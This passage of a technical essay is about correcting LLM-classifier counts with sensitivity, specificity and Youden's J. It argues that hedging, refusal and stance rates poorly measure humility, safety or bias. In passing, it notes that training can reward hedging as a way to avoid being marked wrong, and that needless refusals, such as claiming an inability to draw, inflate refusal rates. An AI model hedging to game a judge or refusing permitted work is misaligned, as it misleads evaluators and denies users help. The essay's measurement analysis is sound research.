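For Gemma 3 in biology, sensitivity is 0.242 lower than for Qwen, and specificity is 0.047 lower. The numerator is then −0.174, and dividing it by 0.38 gives a predicted error of about −46 points. The actual error was −52 points, so the differences in sensitivity and specificity explain most of it.

Using a different formula cannot avoid dividing by J, because the classifier shrinks any true difference between datasets by that factor. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows that even PPI++ needs a weight of 1/J to be unbiased with labels borrowed from another model, and with that weight it is the same as the adjusted count.

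Dividing by J adds little to the error in the refusal example, where J is 0.87. Because refusals are rare, a mismatch in specificity would still bias the estimate far more than one in sensitivity.

### What sharing saves and what it risks

Using the same error rates across datasets reduces the number of labels needed and makes comparisons more precise. An auditor who tracks 20 monthly batches from the same source would need 20,000 labels to label 1,000 examples from each batch, but only 1,000 in total if the rates stay the same. For the second dataset, with twice the refusal rate, separate split samples of 1,000 labels from each dataset would estimate the difference to within about ±1.0 points, compared with ±0.4 for shared rates.

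A small difference in specificity between the datasets can erase that advantage. A difference of one percentage point biases the shared comparison by about 1.1 points, which is more than the whole margin from separate labels. The case for sharing is therefore strongest when the same model, prompts and filters produced both datasets, and weakest when the datasets come from different models or sources.

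Labelling each dataset separately doesn't always cost more, either. In the biology test, PPI++ and the shared correction used the same number of labels. PPI++ used labels for both models' answers to half of the questions set aside, while the shared correction used labels for one model's answers to all of them. Sharing saves money when the labels for one dataset already exist or when there are many datasets to compare.

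### Checks before reusing error rates

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* recommends estimating J for each model, then reporting the difference in J with a confidence interval. An interval that clearly excludes zero, as in biology (−0.46 to −0.13), is a strong reason not to use the same error rates across models.

An interval that includes zero proves much less. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in J with Mistral Large ran from −0.25 to +0.02. The true difference in accuracy between the two models was +0.3 points, but the correction with shared rates gave −8.9 points, with an interval of −15.6 to −3.0. On engineering questions, the interval for the difference in J also included zero, but only because two differences partly offset each other. The judge's specificity was 0.16 lower for Gemma than for Qwen, clearly more than chance, while its sensitivity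 was 0.06 higher. The shared correction gave a difference in accuracy of +20.8 points, when the true difference was +1.2.

The difference in J is an especially imprecise check when the category is rare. With 1,000 random labels from each dataset, about 34 of them refusals, its margin of error is around ±0.14, nearly all of it from uncertainty in sensitivity. That margin would hide a fall in specificity from 0.97 to 0.95, even though the same flagged share would then imply a true rate of 1.2% instead of 3.45%. It is better to compare specificity directly, or to put the differences in sensitivity and specificity into the formula for the error.

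A plausible difference between two models doesn't show that the rates behind it are right. On law questions, the raw counts put Gemma's accuracy 2.5 points above Qwen's, close to the true difference of 2.6. But they put Gemma's accuracy at 72.3% when it was 33.4%, and Qwen's at 69.8% when it was 30.8%. The difference was nearly right only because the judge happened to overrate both models by about 39 points.

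For refusals, the useful check that takes the least work is to read 100 randomly chosen flagged responses from the new dataset. If 6.0% of responses are flagged and the old error rates still hold, including a specificity of 0.97, about 52 of the 100 should be refusals. If the specificity has changed to 0.98, there should be about 68. If it is 0.95, there should be about 18, and if it is 0.94, none. The margin of error on such a count is about ±10, so the check would easily detect the larger changes.

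The auditor should also read some unflagged responses to look for missed refusals. If the old error rates still hold, 300 unflagged responses should contain about one refusal. Five or more would turn up by chance in only about one audit in 200, so finding that many would suggest that the new dataset contains a kind of refusal the classifier doesn't recognise.

Concept shift needs a different check, because labellers with a new understanding of "refusal" will produce consistent labels based on a different definition. Mixing 50 responses from the old sample in with the new ones, without telling the labellers, would show whether they still apply the old rule. If they label the old borderline cases differently than before, the error rates need to be measured again under the new rule.

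When two models answer the same prompts, the uncertainty calculation should keep each pair of answers together, because if one model refuses a prompt, the other is more likely to refuse it too. The study did this by resampling prompts instead of individual answers.

The check on 100 flagged and 300 unflagged responses is also a small split sample. If the auditor draws both groups at random, they can use these 400 labels to estimate the new dataset's refusal rate to within about ±0.9 points, without error rates from another dataset. This margin is approximate because it depends on about one expected miss. The adjusted count had a margin of ±1.26 points from 1,000 random labels, even with the right error rates. So an auditor who can label enough responses to check whether the old rates still apply often doesn't need those rates.

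## Whether a hedging rate measures epistemic humility

The methods for correcting a classifier's count all estimate the number that careful human labellers would have reached. For hedges, that is the share of responses containing language that the codebook defines as a hedge. But an auditor often wants to use this share to measure epistemic humility, which means expressing doubt where it is warranted. The share does not measure this, because it includes every response that hedges, whether or not the doubt was warranted.

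Two hypothetical datasets each contain 1,000 answers to factual questions, of which 300 are wrong and 300 contain a hedge. Both have a hedging rate of 30%.

| | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers with a hedge | 240 of 300 (80%) | 90 of 300 (30%) |
| Right answers with a hedge | 60 of 700 (8.6%) | 210 of 700 (30%) |
| Hedged answers that are wrong | 80% | 30% |
| Unhedged answers that are wrong | 8.6% | 30% |

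A reader who checked only the hedged answers would find 240 of the 300 errors in the first dataset. In the second, the same check would find 90 errors, the number expected from checking 300 answers at random.

Youden's J can measure this difference if we treat a hedge as a flag for a wrong answer. It is 0.80 − 0.086 = 0.71 in the first dataset and 0 in the second. To calculate it, someone has to label answers for correctness as well as hedging. About 200 random answers from each dataset would be enough to estimate J to within roughly 0.1.

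### Testing construct validity

Construct validity is how well a measure captures the concept it is named after. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, adapted the idea from the social sciences for computer systems. They treat validity as a matter of degree, judged using several kinds of evidence, four of which are especially relevant to hedging.

A measure has content validity if it covers the relevant parts of a concept and nothing else. Jacobs and Wallach criticise a risk score used in US courts because it defines reoffending as a new arrest, which includes false arrests and leaves out crimes that never led to an arrest. A hedging rate similarly leaves out other ways of expressing doubt, such as asking what the user meant. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested models on a puzzle in which a person describes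 a piece and the model places it. GPT-5 asked for clarification on 16.7% of the turns that used images, nearly always with a direct question. Generic hedges stayed below 1%, so a hedge count would miss almost all the doubt that GPT-5 expressed.

A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with already validated measures of the same concept. An auditor could compare a model's hedging with the numerical confidence it gives when asked. Agreement between two LLM judges that both count hedges is much weaker evidence, because both may count polite phrases as doubt. Jacobs and Wallach give the same warning about comparing two risk scores that both rely on arrests.

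A measure has discriminant validity if it doesn't vary with things unrelated to the concept. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study allows a test of this because it gave four models the same moral disputes presented in different ways. Retelling a dispute in the third person made the models' explanations more confident, but only by 0.08 markers per 100 words. Changing the instructions had a much larger effect. With no instructions, the models withheld a verdict in 21.0% of responses, compared with 0.2% when the prompt asked for an explanation followed by a verdict. (The true gap may be smaller, since the LLM that sorted the free-form responses overused "no verdict".) An auditor who used withheld verdicts to measure humility would therefore have measured mostly the effect of the prompt.

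Finally, a measure has predictive validity if it predicts other things that should accompany the concept. Warranted doubt should be more common on wrong answers, as it is in the first invented dataset.

### Why correcting the count isn't enough

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish a broad concept, the explicit definition chosen for it, the instrument that applies the definition, and the resulting measurements. Here the concept is humility, the definition might be "language that weakens a claim", the instrument is the codebook and classifier, and the measurement is 30%. Correcting for sensitivity and specificity brings the measurement into line with the hand labels, but those labels follow the same definition, so they can't be used to detect a poor definition. Even a perfect correction would give 30% for both invented datasets.

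Wallach and colleagues argue that testing an instrument on labelled data, which some developers consider sufficient validation, reflects "a single, very narrow definition of validity". They also say that validity must be re-examined whenever an instrument is used for a new purpose or population. That seems right for hedges, since a count that works well for comparing writing styles may be useless for finding errors.

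High agreement between labellers doesn't solve the problem either. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version with a key detail removed, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two people labelled the answers as correct, incorrect or abstained, with a κ of 0.853 on the answers they both labelled. But both had usually marked requests for the missing detail as incorrect, when they should have been abstentions under the rubric. The team found this by checking the labels against the rubric, and changed 247 of them. Without these changes, the reported error rate on incomplete questions could have been as high as 68% instead of 52%.

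*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies measurement theory to LLM judges, distinguishes random errors, which make a measure unreliable, from systematic errors, which threaten its validity. The two labellers made the same systematic error, so a count adjusted using their labels would have reproduced it.

### The jobs a hedge does

A hedging rate combines phrases that serve different purposes. Doubt is only one of the reasons people hedge, according to the linguistic research that Paige and colleagues review. In an experiment on trivia questions, people did express more doubt about answers they felt less sure of, and a later multiple-choice test showed that their sense of how sure they were was accurate.

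Hedges can also be polite, as when they soften criticism. In one tutoring study, students solved more problems when their peer tutors hedged, whether or not the tutors had doubts about the material. Other hedges make a description less exact or attribute a claim to someone else.

Hedging phrases in chatbot responses don't always express doubt. "The bridge probably opened in 1932" clearly does, but "You might want to shorten the second paragraph" is a polite instruction, "around forty people" is vague, and "some critics argue that the policy failed" avoids taking responsibility for the claim. A broad codebook would count all four as hedges.

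Training can encourage hedging because a judge will find it hard to mark a claim wrong if the claim is only that something may be true. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to caption images, penalizes excess hedging. Each caption has an allowance of hedges that grows with its length, and every hedge beyond it multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra hedges reduce the reward by 39%. A dataset of captions produced without such a penalty might contain many hedges that are very weak evidence of how clear the images were.

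### Genuine and performed hesitancy

In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) tried to separate language that expresses real uncertainty from language that only sounds uncertain. Genuine markers connect a claim to evidence or a degree of confidence, such as "judging by the biopsy results" or "probably". Performed hesitancy includes stock phrases about complexity, such as "deeply nuanced", and remarks like "it depends on how one defines causation" when no definition follows.

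The corpus consisted of 225 argumentative texts in English. Experts wrote 75 and non-experts another 75, all before November 2022. Four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, generated the other 75 on topics taken from the experts' texts. These are the average numbers of markers per 100 sentences:

| | Experts | Non-experts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine markers | 28.3 | 18.2 | 24.2 |
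| Performed hesitancy | 5.7 | 5.8 | 11.4 |
| Total | 34.0 | 24.0 | 35.6 |
| Performed share of the total | 17% | 24% | 32% |

The models' total was almost the same as the experts', even though performed hesitancy was twice as common in the models' texts. The models also ended 24.0% of their texts by leaving the question open, compared with 2.7% for experts. Bakhshi suggests that phrases such as "remains an open question" may be a stylistic habit.

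This is suggestive, but the corpus is small, and the labels are uncertain because Bakhshi used an LLM to assign them and didn't measure its agreement with people. The prompt also told the models to acknowledge a counterargument and "engage honestly with uncertainty". Bakhshi thinks this probably increased genuine markers and reduced performed ones, but it could just as easily have increased both. The four models didn't differ significantly from one another, but with only 12 to 31 texts from each, the study could have missed fairly large differences.

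Bakhshi's genuine markers include "certainly" and "clearly", which express confidence, so the total in the table isn't strictly a hedging rate. The classification also depends on wording alone, so "probably" counts as genuine even if a model adds it to every sentence.

### Comparing hedges with errors

Sadi and colleagues measured hedging and correctness together. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so J was 0.14, much closer to its value in the second invented dataset than in the first. Of the hedged answers, 64.0% were wrong, compared with 40.2% of the unhedged ones. A hedge was therefore some evidence of an error, but the models didn't hedge about three-quarters of their wrong answers.

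Removing a key detail from the question raised the error rate among attempted answers from 39.1% to 52.0%. The share of wrong answers that contained a hedge rose from 22.3% to 27.3%, an increase that could be due to chance. Of the 471 answers to incomplete questions, 27 mentioned the missing detail or stated an assumption about it.

The exact figures depend on the rubric, which put "likely" and "generally" in a middle category along with plain statements. Many codebooks would count both words as hedges. The labellers also found the scale hard to use at first, and their κ for uncertainty was 0.498 until they reread the definitions and rescored all of those answers.

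Correctness is an imperfect standard for whether doubt was warranted, because a model should also hedge guesses that turn out to be right. Suppose a model knows 400 answers for certain and has to choose between two equally likely options for another 600. It will get about 300 of the 1,000 wrong. If it hedges exactly those 600 guesses, every hedge is warranted, but it will have hedged about 300 of its 700 right answers, and J is only 0.57. Lucky guesses, such as about which chief the user meant, might partly explain why Sadi and colleagues found that hedging on right answers doubled, from 8.2% to 16.4%, when the question was incomplete.

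### Comparing hedges with a model's confidence

The alternative is to compare hedges with the model's own confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, did this for 13 models on 11 datasets. They allowed for the possibility that a model uses "perhaps" differently from people but still uses it consistently. Their method has three steps:

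1. Collect a model's answers and identify the uncertainty marker, if any, in each sentence.
2. Ask the model the same question several more times. The confidence in a sentence is the share of these new answers that don't contradict it, according to an LLM judge.
3. Average the confidence over all the sentences in a dataset that contain a given marker, such as "I think".

If markers have stable meanings, the average for "I think" should predict the model's confidence the next time it uses the phrase. On new questions from the same dataset, the predictions were off by an average of 8 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model. On other datasets, they were off by 12 to 29 points.

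Those errors are large compared with the differences between markers. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the confidence levels of different markers within a dataset had a standard deviation of at most about 22 points, and the average error on other datasets was also 22 points. The larger models used each marker more consistently but didn't separate the markers any better.

The order of the markers, from least to most confident, looked more stable when Liu and Cohan counted "no hedge" as one of them. For Qwen3-32B, the average correlation between the orders on different datasets was 0.88 with "no hedge" and 0.27 without it. Most of the other models they report in detail showed a similar drop, though a small Qwen model showed none. So whether a model hedges seems to carry more information than which hedge it chooses. For an auditor, this favours a yes-or-no label over a scale that ranks "possibly" below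 "probably".

For several models, the confidence behind a marker also tended to be higher on datasets where the model was more accurate. The same phrase can therefore accompany more doubt on hard questions than on easy ones, so equal hedging rates on two datasets needn't mean equal doubt.

The study's prompt told models to use at most one marker per sentence when uncertain, so the results may not describe the hedges models produce unprompted. Consistency is also not quite the same as justified confidence, since a model can repeat the same mistake every time. An auditor can't use the method on a dataset of responses from people or an unknown model, and would have to rely on correctness instead.

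Other work suggests that the weak connection between hedges and confidence can improve. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reports that most models hedge poorly under default prompts but do better with explicit instructions or further training. It also notes that readers differ considerably in how much doubt they think the same phrase expresses.

### What readers and reward models do with hedges

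The placement of hedges matters to the people who read them. Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people recorded turns from the puzzle, without letting most of them see which piece the model had placed. The participants said whether they would accept the move. Each person saw only one kind of message:

| Message from the model | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
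| With a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, with hedges on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, with hedges where the model reported high uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |

For the third message, the researchers knew which moves were wrong and added hedges to about half of them. These hedges helped people reject errors. The fourth message used the same wording, but the model's reported uncertainty separated right from wrong moves no better than chance on the turns in the study, so the hedges were unrelated to the errors, as in the second invented dataset. They made people reject more moves, both right and wrong, and people told the two apart less well than with the description alone. The fourth message probably also contained more hedges than the third, so placement may not explain the whole difference between them.

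Reward models, which score responses during training, tend to penalise hedges even on wrong answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers. They argue that a good reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. All five models preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer contained the hedge, their accuracy in picking it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%.

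Fein and colleagues reduced the bias by finding the direction in each model's internal activity that distinguished hedged answers from direct ones, and removing it. Afterwards, the reward models scored direct answers higher on questions where they could already pick the right answer, and hedged answers higher where they couldn't.

This is another reason to be cautious about a hedging rate in training data. Developers often use a reward model to choose among several candidate responses. If that model gives hedged responses lower scores, the chosen responses will contain fewer hedges, even when the doubt was warranted. A low rate could then be due more to this selection than to the model that wrote the responses. The similar bias in LLM judges can distort J. If a judge marked a tenth of the hedged right answers in the second invented dataset as wrong and made no other mistakes, J would rise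 from 0 to about 0.07.

### Where a plain rate is still useful

Researchers can still use a hedging rate to show that two datasets differ in style, provided the classifier makes similar errors on both. This comparison requires no assumption about what the hedges mean.

*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a study of reward models trained on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, used a simple count of hedge words to find an imbalance in its control training set. The preferred responses in that set averaged 6.05 hedge words and the rejected ones 4.43. In the two harmful training sets, the averages were nearly equal (5.76 for preferred and 5.85 for rejected responses in the medical set). The paper suggests that the imbalance may explain why the control model still preferred some harmful responses, since the harmful responses in its test set also had more hedges.

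An auditor who knows the error rate can also use the hedging rate to rule out some forms of humility. If 300 of 1,000 answers are wrong and only 50 contain a hedge, at least 250 wrong answers have none, so the model does not warn of most of its errors. If 900 answers contain a hedge, at least 600 of the 700 right answers do, so the model does not hedge selectively. A rate of 30% rules out neither, because anywhere from none to all of the wrong answers could contain a hedge.

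The proposal to keep "I don't know" answers to 20–30% of a fine-tuning set has the same weakness if that percentage is used to measure humility. A developer could meet the target by attaching "I don't know" to questions the model can answer and leaving its guesses unchanged.

### Refusals as safety and stances as bias

The invented hedging table also works for refusals if harmful requests replace wrong answers and refusals replace hedges. Both models then refuse 30% of requests, but one refuses 240 of the 300 harmful requests and the other only 90. The second model also refuses 210 harmless requests. An auditor has to label the requests as well as the responses to tell the two models apart.

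Even then, safety is hard to define. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for *Measuring what Matters: Construct Validity in Large Language Model Benchmarks* and found that 53.4% presented evidence of construct validity. Of the benchmarks that defined what they measured, 47.8% used a contested definition, and "harmlessness" is one of the review's examples. Under a broad codebook, a model that says it can't draw adds to the refusal rate without being any safer. A response can also be safe without declining anything, for instance if it explains why two cleaning products shouldn't be mixed. Refusal rates are somewhat related to safety, as the experiments on self-mined hardness showed, but not closely enough to be used as a measure of it.

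Stance rates also can't show bias on their own, because bias is a departure from some standard. If a dataset has three left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, calling it biased requires a view about what the ratio should be. An even split isn't always the right standard, since on some questions the evidence favours one side.

The wording of the question can also change the stance rate. Sadi and colleagues gave their five models complete and incomplete versions of 100 opinion questions. Labellers rated 67.8% of the answers to the complete versions as balanced, compared with 27.0% for the incomplete ones. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, models blamed the narrator in 38.2% of cases when the prompt asked for a verdict first, and in 9.2% when it gave no instructions. A difference in stance rates between two datasets could therefore come from their prompts. A more direct test for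 bias is to give a model the same question with the two sides swapped and count how often it treats them differently. An auditor with a fixed dataset can look for such pairs in it, though there may be too few to give a precise rate.
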